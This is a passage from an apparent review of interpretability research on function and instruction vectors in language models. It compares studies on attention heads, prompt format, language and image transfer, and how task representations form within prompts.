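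The researchers conclude that the model follows instructions using heads that play a minor part in learning from demonstrations, and that the heads it uses for demonstrations are less useful for instructions. They base this on how much each set of heads helps in both settings. The table gives the average effect of one head on the probability of the correct answer, in percentage points.

| Model | Demonstration prompts, demonstration heads | Demonstration prompts, instruction heads | Instruction prompts, instruction heads | Instruction prompts, demonstration heads |
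|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 2.56 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.19 |

In every model, instruction heads help more on demonstration prompts than demonstration heads help on instruction prompts. But the important heads generally have larger effects on demonstration prompts. Demonstration heads do better when each effect is measured relative to that of the heads that match the prompt type. They achieve 28 to 50 percent of the instruction heads' effect on instruction prompts, while instruction heads achieve 16 to 25 percent of the demonstration heads' effect on demonstration prompts.

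Davidson and colleagues reply to a similar worry that the median head has a larger effect with instructions than with demonstrations. This is weak evidence because the median head has almost no effect in either setting. The mixed vectors are better evidence, but they differ both in which heads were used and in which kind of prompt produced the heads' outputs. Instruction heads may have done better because their outputs came from demonstrations, which could carry a stronger task signal. The asymmetry may be real, but these results don't establish that instruction heads are more general.

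### Do the two vectors carry different information?

If instructions and demonstrations produce different information about the task, adding the vectors from both should work better than adding only one. It did in three of the four main models. The exception was the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, where the standard injection layer seems to work poorly for these vectors.

However, adding two vectors also makes a larger change to the hidden state. As a control, Davidson and colleagues added the same vector twice. For some models and tests, this worked about as well as adding one of each, so part of the benefit comes from the larger change. The control matched the combination less often when the researchers tested a vector in a type of prompt it did not come from, such as an instruction vector in a prompt with shuffled demonstrations. The two vectors may therefore carry some complementary information,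 though the experiment doesn't show how much.

Each vector also worked less well in the other's setting, and vectors from instructions lost more. Davidson and colleagues suggest that this is partly due to how they chose the heads. They chose the demonstration heads for their ability to overcome shuffled demonstrations, so we would expect these heads to do this better than heads chosen in prompts without any.

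The small overlap between heads is also weaker evidence than it seems. In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) kept the instructions fixed and compared two ways of selecting heads, Todd and colleagues' causal search and a method that traces the answer's score backwards through the network. The backward method favours heads that contribute to the answer by attending to words that define the task, such as "country" in "Predict the country of the capital city".

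The two methods chose mostly different heads. Both sets could induce tasks, and the backward method raised average accuracy by up to 19.4 percentage points. This gain seems to come from finding a single set of heads that works for many tasks. Capitalisation and translation worked only with the backward method's shared set, but when the researchers chose separate heads for each task, the causal search did about as well. The backward method also processed samples about 500 times as fast, because a single backward pass scores all the heads.

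If two methods can find different heads for the same instructions, finding different heads for instructions and demonstrations doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents the task in two ways. Adler and colleagues' results with demonstrations suggest the same redundancy. Davidson and colleagues used one selection method for both kinds of prompt, so a change of method can't explain the difference they found. But when many heads carry enough information about a task, a modest change in their ranking can replace most of the top 20.

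Pham and colleagues also changed the injection by adding each head's average output where that head normally writes, instead of adding one sum at one layer. This raised accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points. Todd and colleagues had found little difference between the two methods with demonstrations, so the task signal from instructions may be more spread out than the signal from demonstrations. Davidson and colleagues reached a similar view because their top instruction heads had smaller effects.

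Strict scoring lowers the accuracy figures. Pham and colleagues examined 41 failures on antonyms and found that 17 were synonyms of the expected answer, such as "bad" instead of "evil". Another nine were the beginnings of plausible antonyms, such as "un". Counting these as successes raised accuracy on the task to 96 percent. A function vector derived from instructions can therefore transfer this task very well, even though it has little in common with the demonstration vector at the level of individual attention heads.

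### Changing the prompt format

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) used only demonstrations but varied their format. They tested seven relations: antonyms, synonyms, translations, past tenses, plurals, categories ("apple" to "fruit") and effects of causes ("rain" to "wet"). They presented each relation in open-ended English prompts, open-ended French or Spanish prompts, and English multiple-choice prompts. A multiple-choice antonym item might give "unveil" with the options "optional", "mild", "con" and "conceal", with "(d)" as the answer.

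They wrote 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format and tested Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B). Within each model, they used the same heads for every prompt, so the vectors could differ only in what those heads output.

Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. But vectors for different relations had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B when they came from the same type of format. It would be easy to tell from similarity alone whether a vector came from a multiple-choice prompt, but much harder to tell which relation it was for.

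The multiple-choice prompts require a letter as the answer, which might explain the difference. Opiełka and colleagues therefore tried a version in which the model answers with the word itself, but the function vectors still grouped by format.

They then looked for heads that represent a relation in the same way across formats. For each head, they measured how similar its outputs were for every pair of the 1,050 prompts. A head received a high score if its outputs tended to be more similar for prompts that shared a relation than for prompts that didn't, whatever their formats. They call the sum of the highest-scoring heads' outputs a concept vector.

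Concept vectors come from almost entirely different heads than function vectors, although both kinds of head are in similar layers. None of the top five heads overlapped in any model. Among the top 20, the overlap ranged from none to four. Among the top 100, 28 heads overlapped in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about ten expected by chance. Concept vectors also retain some information about the format, with an average similarity of 0.55 within each type of format.

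To compare the vectors' effects, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts that contain two tasks. One prompt has three pairs of English antonyms and two translations from English to French, and ends with the query "salty". Without injection, Llama 3.1 70B assigns 49 percent probability to the first token of "salé", the French translation, and 2 percent to "sweet". They then injected antonym vectors from each format. The table shows the two tokens whose probabilities rose the most, with the gains in percentage points.

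| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
| Multiple-choice English | "(" +53, "A" +1 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

The function vector from French prompts promoted the beginnings of French antonyms, such as "sucré" and "doux". The one from multiple-choice prompts promoted an opening bracket, the start of an answer like "(d)", and "sweet" was not among its top five tokens. The concept vector favoured "sweet" every time.

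More generally, function vectors had larger effects when the format of their source matched the new prompt, while concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects across formats. In another test, with Spanish antonyms and translations from Spanish to English, concept vectors from English prompts promoted the correct Spanish antonym, such as "muerto" (dead) for the query "vivo" (alive). It seems that the concept vector strengthens the antonym relation and the prompt determines the language of the answer.

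But concept vectors have very little effect when the prompt contains only a query, though they can strengthen a task that the prompt already shows. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept-vector heads may detect the relation while function-vector heads carry it out, or that concept-vector heads may belong to a backup mechanism. Their evidence doesn't decide between these explanations. Either way, the heads that represent a relation most independently of format aren't the ones that best induce it.

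### Could the vector be a sum of task and format?

Nearly orthogonal vectors may seem to rule out a common task part. They don't, if the format makes up most of each vector. Suppose that the vector for task *t* in format *f* is

*v*(*t*, *f*) = *a*(*t*) + *b*(*f*)

If every task part *a* has length 1, every format part *b* has length 3, and all the parts are orthogonal, then each vector has a squared length of 1 + 9 = 10. Vectors for two different tasks in the same format share only the format part, so their similarity is 9/10. Vectors for the same task in two formats share only the task part, so their similarity is 1/10.

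This is close to the pattern Opiełka and colleagues found, even though the task part in the example is identical in every format. They argue that a shared representation of the relation should show up in the cosine similarity, but it will do so only if it makes up enough of the vector to raise the similarity noticeably.

One of their own experiments suggests that multiple-choice prompts produce information about the relation that the model can also use in open-ended prompts. They patched a single head's average output on multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English prompts with broken demonstrations. In Llama 3.1 70B, the most effective head raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 0.23. Patching in the other direction had almost no effect (0.02), perhaps because in a multiple-choice prompt the model also has to find the right option and its letter.

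These patches identified some of the same function-vector heads as before and none of the top concept-vector heads. The method tests one head at a time, so it could miss heads that only have an effect together. Still, the results give no evidence that the model relies on concept-vector heads to carry a relation from one format to another.

Injection strength may explain why the patching result seems to conflict with the "salty" example, in which the multiple-choice vector mostly produced a bracket. In that example, the researchers injected the sum of five heads at ten times its normal strength, which would add a lot of the format part if that part is large. One could test this explanation by averaging the multiple-choice vectors over all seven relations, subtracting that average from the antonym vector, and injecting the remainder. If the remainder promoted "sweet", the original vector would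 have contained the relation.

*From Stories to Features* (2026), a study of other vectors, also suggests caution about cosine similarity. It examined vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts and reports that changing the format of the prompts that produced them moved the vectors for different concepts in similar ways. Ten directions accounted for 71 to 75 percent of the movement, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 percent if the movements had been random. If each vector were exactly the sum of a concept part and a format part, changing the format would move every vector by the same amount in a single direction, so these vectors fit that description only partly.

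*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) studies vectors that researchers add to a model's activations to promote a behaviour. For the same behaviour, vectors from different types of prompt had similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, and no type was consistently better than the others. For many pairs of prompt types, the vectors tended to work well on the same datasets, with correlations above 0.8, but agreement on individual examples was much more mixed. Vectors that point in quite different directions can therefore have similar effects on average but different effects on individual inputs.

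Smaller changes of format seem to matter less. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) compares function vectors across eight prompt templates in natural, symbolic, question and formal styles. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, antonym vectors reached 73.8 percent accuracy in the template that produced them and 74.4 percent in other templates. Vectors for plurals and past tenses lost less than 10 percentage points in other templates. Across six models, the paper found no statistically significant drop in transfer between styles compared with transfer within a style.

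English-to-Spanish translation lost more, 17.6 percentage points, but most of that loss came from a few templates whose vectors were already weak. In general, a vector's accuracy in its own template predicted its accuracy elsewhere well. These results are hard to explain if function vectors only record the appearance of the prompt.

### Changing the language

Translation offers a different test, because a vector from English-to-French examples could represent translation in general or only translation into French. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors from Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, using translations of English words into French, German and Spanish. They then injected each vector into prompts containing a new English word and no examples, and checked for the correct translation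 in ten languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Russian.

The correct translation moved up the model's ranking of possible next tokens in all ten languages, even though each vector came from only one target language. For "password", injecting one vector into Llama raised the probability of Spanish "contraseña" by 21.4 percentage points. The probabilities of the Chinese, Japanese and Czech translations rose by only about half a percentage point each.

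The translation directions shared eight of their top ten heads in Gemma, seven in Llama and six in Tiny Aya, which fits this result. When Laiyk and colleagues removed the vector's direction from the hidden states, translation became worse in several languages, while accuracy on 11 general benchmarks changed by no more than three percentage points. The vector's direction therefore seems to matter for translation even when no one adds extra activity along it.

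This is good evidence that the vectors share a translation signal, but it doesn't show that a French vector makes a model translate correctly into Hindi. Laiyk and colleagues measured rank rather than accuracy, and they acknowledge that moving from rank 10,000 to 5,000 counts as a large gain. They also tested only single words, in models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Todd and colleagues' French vector often produced French in sentences with no other French, so at least some vectors must also contain information about the target language.

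Opiełka and colleagues found a related effect in their larger models. In prompts that mixed English antonyms with French translations, function vectors from Spanish prompts promoted the French translation almost as much as vectors from French prompts did. The Spanish vectors seem to have carried a general signal for translation or foreign-language text rather than a signal specific to Spanish, while the French examples in the prompt determined which language the model used.

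An example from Pham and colleagues shows why this signal isn't necessarily the same as the translation task. They injected an English-to-Spanish vector into Llama 3.2 3B after the sentence "I love Yellowstone National Park." The model continued in English when they used the standard method, but with their improved method it replied "Me too!" and then asked a question in Spanish. The vector had changed the language without making the model translate the sentence.

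### From text to images

Switching from text to images changes the input much more than switching templates does. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, studied models that accept both. They used six tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a food's colour. The inputs in the examples were either words or images, and the answers were always words.

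Following Hendel and colleagues, they extracted a task vector from five text examples and patched it into a run whose query was an image. The table compares the accuracy of patching with that of putting the same examples in the prompt. Always giving the most common answer among the examples would score 0.14.

| Model | Text examples in prompt | Text vector patched | Image examples in prompt | Image vector patched |
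|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.32 | not tested | not tested |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Idefics2 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.31 |

Patching in the vector from text examples worked better than giving the models the examples themselves. When the models had text examples followed by an image, they often described the image instead of applying the task. The examples had produced a usable task state, but the models didn't use it properly until the researchers patched it into the right place.

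The text vector also did better than the image vector. Luo and colleagues suggest that image examples produce a noisier task state because the model has to recognise what is in each image before working out the task. They found that written instructions could also produce useful vectors for image queries, and that averaging these with vectors from examples reduced the number of examples needed.

Developers build some vision-language models by training an existing language model to handle images. Luo and colleagues extracted vectors from the original text-only models and patched them into the vision-language models. This worked slightly better than using the vision-language models' own vectors, with average accuracies of 0.37 in LLaVA and 0.52 in Idefics2. Vectors for the same task had cosine similarities of 0.95 and 0.89 between the original and vision-language models, although even vectors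 for mismatched tasks had a similarity of 0.58. Training on images evidently left much of the task representation intact.

Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, tested tasks that depend on the image. Each demonstration showed a picture with several objects, named one of them, and gave as the answer an object in a given relation to it, such as the one above it. The researchers used Todd and colleagues' procedure to find ten heads for each relation. They corrupted prompts by choosing answers that stood in a different relation to the named object in each demonstration.

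On pictures of objects that did not appear during extraction, the vectors gave only a small advantage over demonstrations. Qwen3-VL scored 23.3 percent with the vector and 21.3 percent with demonstrations, while OpenFlamingo scored 11 and 9.4 percent. Fu and colleagues then trained each vector on 1,000 examples without changing the model. This raised accuracy on the new objects to 72.2 percent for Qwen3-VL but only 13.6 percent for OpenFlamingo.

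The trained vector in Qwen3-VL works on objects it was never trained with, so it is fairly independent of particular objects. But it is a different kind of evidence from an extracted vector, because it shows only that the model can perform the relation when given a suitable vector. The low score of the untrained vector suggests that the model doesn't produce one as good from demonstrations.

Fu and colleagues also combined vectors to represent relations such as "above left". They weighted each vector in proportion to how probable it made the correct answer in one example. On new pictures, Qwen3-VL's accuracy was 45.1 percent with the combined vector and 28.7 percent with four demonstrations. OpenFlamingo's was 16.8 percent with the vector and 8.1 percent with the demonstrations. Spatial relations may be an unusually favourable case because "above left" is a combination of "above" and "left".

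### Surface form or a way of answering?

Opiełka and colleagues interpret their results as showing that function vectors mix a relation with the surface form of the prompt, so that a vector represents something like "antonym in multiple-choice format". Another possibility is that the vector specifies both which relation to apply and how to answer. The opening bracket would then be part of the task, because a model that has to answer "(d)" needs to start with a bracket.

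If function vectors record surface form, changing a template's style or replacing words with images should disrupt them. If they specify a way of answering, these changes should have little effect as long as the model still has to produce the same kind of answer. The results for templates and images fit the second interpretation better, although Luo and colleagues used whole hidden states rather than function vectors. The effects of French and multiple-choice prompts also fit it, since those prompts change the answer the model has to give.

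The function vectors for multiple-choice prompts with words as answers are harder to explain, because they differ from those for open-ended prompts even though the model answers with a word in both. Choosing a word from four options is plausibly a different operation from recalling one, but counting this as a different "way of answering" makes the idea broad enough to cover almost any change of format that affects the vector.

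A better experiment would vary the prompt's appearance separately from the operation the model must perform. A prompt could show four options but require an antonym that is not among them. It would look like multiple choice, but the model would have to recall a word. A function vector resembling the usual multiple-choice vector would suggest that the vector reflects the prompt's surface form, while one resembling the open-ended vector would suggest that it reflects how the model finds the answer.

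A representation of a task may include the required response as well as the relation between input and answer. A person who has to say the opposite of "salty" and a person who has to press the button next to that opposite apply the same relation, but they prepare different responses. In psychology, a task set ordinarily includes that preparation. A function vector that changes with the required response could therefore still be separate from the query, even though it isn't a pure representation of the relation.

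## Where in the prompt is the task held, and when is it in use?

Researchers took most of the vectors described so far from the last token of a prompt. That token comes after the query, so they had to use dummy queries or averaging to keep information about the query out of the vectors.

A state that forms before the query needs no such precaution. In the prompt "Given an adjective, state its antonym. hot", the hidden state at the full stop can't contain anything about "hot", which comes later. If that state makes the model produce antonyms, the model has represented the task without the input. But the model could also identify the task only when it processes the query or has to answer.

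### Moving an instruction to a bare query

Bigoulaeva and colleagues looked for such an early state in OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They used the two pairs of tasks mentioned at the start (giving an adjective's comparative or its antonym, and giving an animal's colour or saying whether it can fly) and four harder tasks from the BIG-bench benchmark, such as identifying which of two statements is sarcastic.

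They first ran the model on the full prompt and recorded the hidden state at the last token of the instruction, which is a punctuation mark. Then they ran it on the query with only a meaningless filler token in front. Finally, they repeated this second run and overwrote the filler token's state at layer *l* with the recorded state from the same layer:

*h*(*l*, filler token) ← *h*(*l*, last token of the instruction)

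The query tokens come after the filler token, so they can attend to the patched state as they would to the end of a real instruction. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call the recorded states instruction vectors.

Each patch's score is the reciprocal rank of the correct answer, which is 1 if the model ranks that answer first, 1/2 if second, and so on. An average gain of 0.17 could mean that the answer rose from far down the list to about sixth place on every prompt, or that it rose to first place on 17 percent of them. The table gives the largest gains in the 1B model from patching one, two or three layers at once.

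| Task | Base model | After training on example responses |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.14 / 0.16 / 0.16 | 0.14 / 0.14 / 0.14 |
| Comparative | 0.08 / 0.08 / 0.08 | 0.08 / 0.08 / 0.07 |
| Animal's colour | 0.11 / 0.15 / 0.16 | at most 0.08 / 0.11 / 0.18 |
| Whether it can fly | at most 0.05 / 0.17 / 0.22 | at most 0.02 / 0.05 / 0.06 |

The instruction vector helps on all four tasks, and some layers matter much more than others. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that the representation of the instruction is fairly localised. However, they patched only from the instruction's last token, so this experiment doesn't show that the last token carries more information about the task than the tokens before it.

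The gains are also small. In the 7B models the largest gain was 0.13, and on the colour task no patch gained more than 0.02. On the BIG-bench tasks, patching the 1B model trained on example responses gave no gain. The end of a simple instruction carries some of the task to a new query, but it works much less well than the instruction itself.

To find out whether these states depend on the exact wording, the researchers had a language model write 200 paraphrases of each instruction. A linear probe identified each paraphrase's task from the hidden state with over 98 percent accuracy. It worked in both base and post-trained models, so the tasks are distinguishable even without post-training. But many paraphrases of the antonym instruction probably contain the same few words, such as "opposite", and the probe may have relied on those. The patching experiments used only the standard wording, so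 we don't know whether the paraphrases would carry the task equally well.

### Superadditivity

Two layers sometimes achieve more together than one would expect from their separate effects. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call a pair of layers *i* and *j* superadditive if

gain from patching *i* and *j* together ≥ gain from *i* alone + gain from *j* alone

The clearest case is the base 1B model on the question of whether an animal can fly. Patching layers 4 and 8 together gained 0.17. Patching either layer alone gained at most 0.05, so the separate gains total no more than 0.10. The researchers infer that the states at different layers interact nonlinearly. They warn that testing one component at a time will underrate components that only work in combination.

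The paper's results don't support its description of superadditivity as a general property of instruction vectors. On the comparative task, the best single layer did as well as any pair. On the colour task in the base model, layers 6 and 7 gained 0.11 and 0.10 separately but only 0.14 together, less than the sum. The definition also includes ties, so a pair counts as superadditive even if the second layer adds nothing.

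The paper's significance tests don't help. The paper scores each of 100 prompts as 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. The published statistics match a comparison of these scores with 50 instead of 0.5, which would make almost any result look overwhelmingly significant. The statistic for layers 4 and 8 implies that the inequality held on 44 of the 100 prompts, so the high average must come from large gains on a minority of them.

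Drift in the patched state may also explain why two layers sometimes work better than one. After a patch at layer 4, the filler token's state passes through the next few layers without the rest of the instruction before it, and moves away from what it would have been in the full prompt. A second patch at layer 8 corrects this, so the query's tokens can read a good copy of the instruction state over more layers.

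The scoring could also make the effects look superadditive. Moving an answer from 20th to 10th place gains 0.05, while moving it from second to first gains 0.5, so two equal effects can look superadditive in the score even if they only add up inside the model. The researchers also measured the answer's logit (its raw score before the model converts scores to probabilities), which avoids this problem, and they report superadditivity there too. But some pairs again fall short of the sum. In the 7B model with the most post-training, layers 0 and 1 raised the logit on the flying task by 4.05 and 3.44 separately and by 4.41 together.

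Superadditivity concerns two layers that both carry the instruction, so it is different from the interaction between task and input. Even strong superadditivity would not show whether the hidden state for "hot" under the antonym task is the sum of a part for the task and a part for "hot".

### Does the instruction select a circuit?

The patching results don't explain how the rest of the model uses an instruction vector. To study this, Bigoulaeva and colleagues developed a method without patching. It works because the nonlinear parts of a transformer behave like linear ones for any single input. For example, a common type of feed-forward unit passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Once we know which numbers were positive for a given input, we can write the step as multiplication by a fixed matrix.

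Doing this at every layer turns the model's computation into a sum over paths. Each path starts at one token of the prompt, runs through a series of attention heads and feed-forward networks, and ends at the last token, where it contributes to the score of every token in the vocabulary. There are too many paths to list, so the researchers follow each head only to the token it attends to most, or to its top two or three. They keep a path if its own contribution puts the correct answer among the 100 highest-scoring tokens.

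More of these paths usually started at the last token of the instruction than at the other tokens examined. The flying task was an exception. Its instruction has a second sentence, which tells the model to print "yes" or "no", and more paths started at the full stop ending the first sentence than at any other token examined. By that point the instruction is complete apart from the answer format. This supports the idea that the model prepares the task as soon as it can, but the evidence comes from a single instruction in 1B models.

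The researchers then compared the attention heads on these paths for the comparative and antonym instructions. The table shows the heads active for both tasks as a share of those active for at least one. In each cell, the first figure comes from following one token per head and the second from following two.

| 1B model | Layers 0–2 | Layers 6–9 | Layers 10–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.76 / 1.00 | 0.50 / 0.93 | 0.71 / 0.58 |
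| Trained on example responses | 0.95 / 0.93 | 0.33 / 0.67 | 0.73 / 0.75 |
| Also trained on preferences | 0.91 / 0.94 | 0.29 / 0.70 | 0.50 / 0.83 |

In the first three layers, both instructions use nearly the same heads. In layers 6 to 9 they share fewer, especially after post-training. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that the early layers build every instruction vector in much the same way, and that the vector then acts as a "circuit selector", determining which heads process the query. They think a base model can build instruction vectors but needs instruction tuning before the vectors can select circuits.

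The evidence for this last claim is weak. The base model already uses different heads for the two tasks in some layers, and when the method follows two tokens per head, the base model's last six layers differ more between tasks than those of the tuned models. Tuning may mainly change the depth at which the tasks diverge.

Some divergence is also likely whatever the instruction vector does, because the method keeps only paths that favour the correct answer. That answer is "hotter" for one task and "cold" for the other, and different heads may promote the two words. A more convincing test would be to patch the antonym vector into a comparative prompt and check whether the later heads switch to the antonym pattern. Still, the proposal fits Todd and colleagues' finding that a function vector triggers computation in later layers instead of producing the answer directly.

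### Decodable tasks and transferable tasks

The results differ when the prompt gives the task through demonstrations. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. In their prompts, every input follows "Q:" and every answer follows "A:" on the next line. These layout tokens are the same in every task, so the researchers could test what information each one carries.

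They ran two tests on each layout token. First, they trained a linear probe to identify which of 14 simple tasks the prompt demonstrated. Second, following Hendel and colleagues, they patched the token's hidden state into the same token of a prompt with no demonstrations and checked whether the model performed the task. They searched for the best layer separately for each token.

The probe identified the task almost perfectly at every layout token once the prompt contained a full example. Patching from any layout token other than the colon directly before the answer almost always failed. The few exceptions included choosing the first word of a list, where the answer can match the start of the input. Function vectors showed the same pattern in Qwen3, though the researchers couldn't get them to work in Gemma 3.

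A probe can therefore decode the task from the tokens between examples, even though moving that information to a new prompt usually has no effect. Some of the probe's success may come from vocabulary, since a prompt full of countries is easy to tell from one full of adjectives. But it also did well on nine list tasks that draw on the same words, such as reversing a list and shifting its items by one place, so these tokens do seem to carry information about the task itself.

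Li and colleagues call the decodable representation "inert", but some of their other results suggest that this is too strong. In the main experiment, they patched the state from the colon after "Q" into the same position in the new prompt. Patching it into the colon before the answer instead partly restored performance on some tasks. The failure at the colon after "Q" therefore depends partly on where the state is inserted, as well as on what it contains. The result also bears on whether the model represents the task separately from the input, because the colon after "Q" comes before the query and its state cannot contain it.

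The two kinds of representation also overlap. Probes trained on the other layout tokens could identify the task at the colon before the answer, with perfect accuracy for tasks with a single answer and about 75 to 80 percent for list operations.

### How much of a task does one token hold?

If the state before the answer summarises the examples in the prompt, it should improve as more are added. Li and colleagues varied the number of examples from 0 to 32. On 12 of the 14 simple tasks, the vector's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's ordinary accuracy. With more examples, vectors for the same task also tended to become more alike in Gemma 3, but they became more varied in some Qwen3 models.

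The other two tasks were counting the colours and counting the fruits among three words. Gemma 3 got much better at both with more examples, but in all three model sizes the vector recovered less than half of this accuracy, even after 32 examples. Li and colleagues suggest that the model has to keep a running count, and that it either doesn't compress this process into one state or can't restart it from one. The vectors worked normally for giving the position of the colour or fruit in the same kind of list, so the difficulty isn't with lists or categories in general. How well a task transfers evidently depends on the model too, since in Qwen3 the counting tasks again transferred poorly, but so did English-to-French translation and choosing the first of five words.

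The researchers also tested tasks with several parts. In one, the model must give the opposite of a word and then the maker of a product, so that "opponent, iDisk" becomes "ally, Apple". The vector from the colon before the answer made the model produce "ally" but not "Apple". On some tasks that repeat one operation or rearrange a whole list, the same kind of vector worked for the entire answer. Such a vector seems to cover a single subtask, whose output may be one word or several.

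In the multi-part tasks, the model forms part of the later task states at the commas in its own answer. Li and colleagues took the state at the comma before the second answer in a prompt with examples and patched it into the matching comma in a prompt without them. The models then got the next answer right 20 to 46 percent of the time. When the researchers patched in the state from the colon instead, the models succeeded less than half a percent of the time. The comma's state had almost no effect on answers after the next one. A model working through a series of tasks thus seems to set up each one shortly before performing it.

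This also limits what we can conclude from a failed transfer. Li and colleagues patched one token at one layer. If a model spreads a task over several tokens or layers, it may represent the task and still fail this test.

### How the task reaches the last token

Two studies trace the task information at the colon before the answer back to the answers in the demonstrations. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) mapped how information flows in Gemma 2 2B on five tasks. To cut a link between two positions, they replaced what the attention heads at one position read from the other with what the heads would have read in a prompt of random words. Then they looked for a small set of links that would preserve at least 90 percent of the model's accuracy.

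The first experiment used only the links from each input to its answer, and from all the answers and the query to the last separator (the token just before the model's answer). The model kept at least 85 percent of its accuracy on three tasks but less than 60 percent on the capitalisation and capitals tasks. Adding links between the demonstrations recovered most of the lost accuracy. The earlier separators were almost unnecessary, which agrees with Li and colleagues' failure to transfer tasks from most layout tokens.

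The separators mattered more when the demonstrations were ambiguous. The researchers gave the model past-tense prompts in which seven of the ten verbs were like "put", whose past tense is the same as its present, so those examples fit copying just as well as forming the past tense. The full model still scored 95 percent, but cutting every link through the earlier separators lowered this to 85 percent. Those separators can therefore help the model work out the task even if their states don't induce it elsewhere.

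Bakalova and colleagues also tested what the answers pass on to the last separator. Replacing this information with that from other correct demonstrations of the same task did not reduce accuracy. When the replacement came from incorrect pairs, such as France with London, the model failed on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, naming an athlete's sport, it was enough that the pairs consisted of athletes and sports. The last separator therefore depends on the task that the answers convey, not on their particular words, though the researchers note that a probe would probably find the words there too.

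One of their results bears directly on whether the task is separate from the query. The last separator comes after the query, so the model could give more weight there to the demonstrations that most resemble the query. To test this, the researchers replaced the components that determine where the heads attend with those from other prompts for the same task that used different words. Accuracy hardly changed on any of the five tasks. In this model, then, how the model collects the task at the last separator seems to depend very little on the query.

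Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, found a similar route in Gemma 1 2B. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. One group of features, which they call task-detection features, had 97 percent of its total activity on the answers in the demonstrations. Another group, the task-execution features, had 90 percent of its activity on the arrows just before an answer.

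The execution features show the same timing in ordinary text. In the phrase "hot and cold", an antonym feature is active on "and", just before the second word. When Kharlapenko and colleagues removed the detection features, the matching execution features became much less active on most tasks. The model therefore uses the detection features, at least to activate the execution features. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' results, because they tested the layout tokens, not the answers.

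The location of the task also changes from layer to layer. In *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, the prompt gives the content, then the instruction, then a reminder of the answer format. The experiments patch the state at the instruction's keyword, for example replacing the state at "first" with the state at "last". In three Llama models, patching early layers often changed the answer, but patching after a certain depth, which the paper calls the onset, almost never did. After the onset, the model no longer depends on the keyword's own state, presumably because later tokens already carry its information.

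In the 8B model, patching the last token of the prompt began to change the answer only after the onset, and it never worked as well as patching the keyword. Some of the instruction may therefore sit in the tokens between the keyword and the last token. Patching those tokens together with the last one would test this. Two-step tasks, such as looking up a word in a list and then giving its first letter, had their onset at about the same depth as one-step tasks.

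### Early or just in time?

Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested instructions and call their processing "eager", while Li and colleagues tested demonstrations and call the transferable representations "just-in-time". These findings don't necessarily conflict, because an instruction states the task outright and is complete at a definite point before the query, while demonstrations only imply the task. Each new demonstration can change what the model should infer, so there is less reason to settle on a task before the query. The model also uses mostly different attention heads for instructions and demonstrations.

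The researchers also put the patched state in different places. Bigoulaeva and colleagues put it before the query, where every later token could attend to it, and never tested the token just before the answer. Li and colleagues' most successful patches replaced the state at the last token, where the model had to answer. A state might work well when later tokens attend to it but badly when it replaces the last token's state, or the reverse.

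The two papers also define success differently. Li and colleagues required the exact answer, whereas Bigoulaeva and colleagues counted any rise in its rank. A state that lifts the correct answer from 50th place to fifth would count as a success only for Bigoulaeva and colleagues. The gains from instruction vectors were so small that many of these vectors might not have counted as transferable by Li and colleagues' standard.

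The results are compatible if a model stores information about the task early and later assembles a state that can drive the answer. The studies of Gemma support this for demonstrations, where the model stores task information at the answers and gathers it at the last separator. For instructions, the later step is less certain, because Bigoulaeva and colleagues didn't use patching to follow the task to the last token. A direct comparison would give one model the same tasks as demonstrations and as instructions, patch from the end of the task description and from the last token of the prompt, try both destinations, and score every case by whether the model answers correctly.

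## Do the task and the input add up as independent parts?

The experiments so far show that a state can carry a task to new inputs, but they don't show whether that state is the sum of a task part and an input part. To test this, researchers need hidden states for several tasks on the same set of inputs.

Under the additive model, the state is the overall mean plus these two parts, which Yan and colleagues calculate from averages. The task part, or task vector, is the average state under one task minus the overall mean. The input part, or token encoding, is the average state at one current token, again minus the overall mean. Suppose that a hidden state is a single number, with these invented values for two tasks and two words:

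| | "hot" | "small" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| French | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The overall mean is 4. The antonym vector is 5 − 4 = 1, the French vector is −1, and the two words have encodings of 2 and −2. Each state is exactly the sum of its parts. For "hot" under the antonym task, 4 + 1 + 2 = 7. Now suppose that the values are these instead:

| | "hot" | "small" | Average |
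|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 10 | 0 | 5 |
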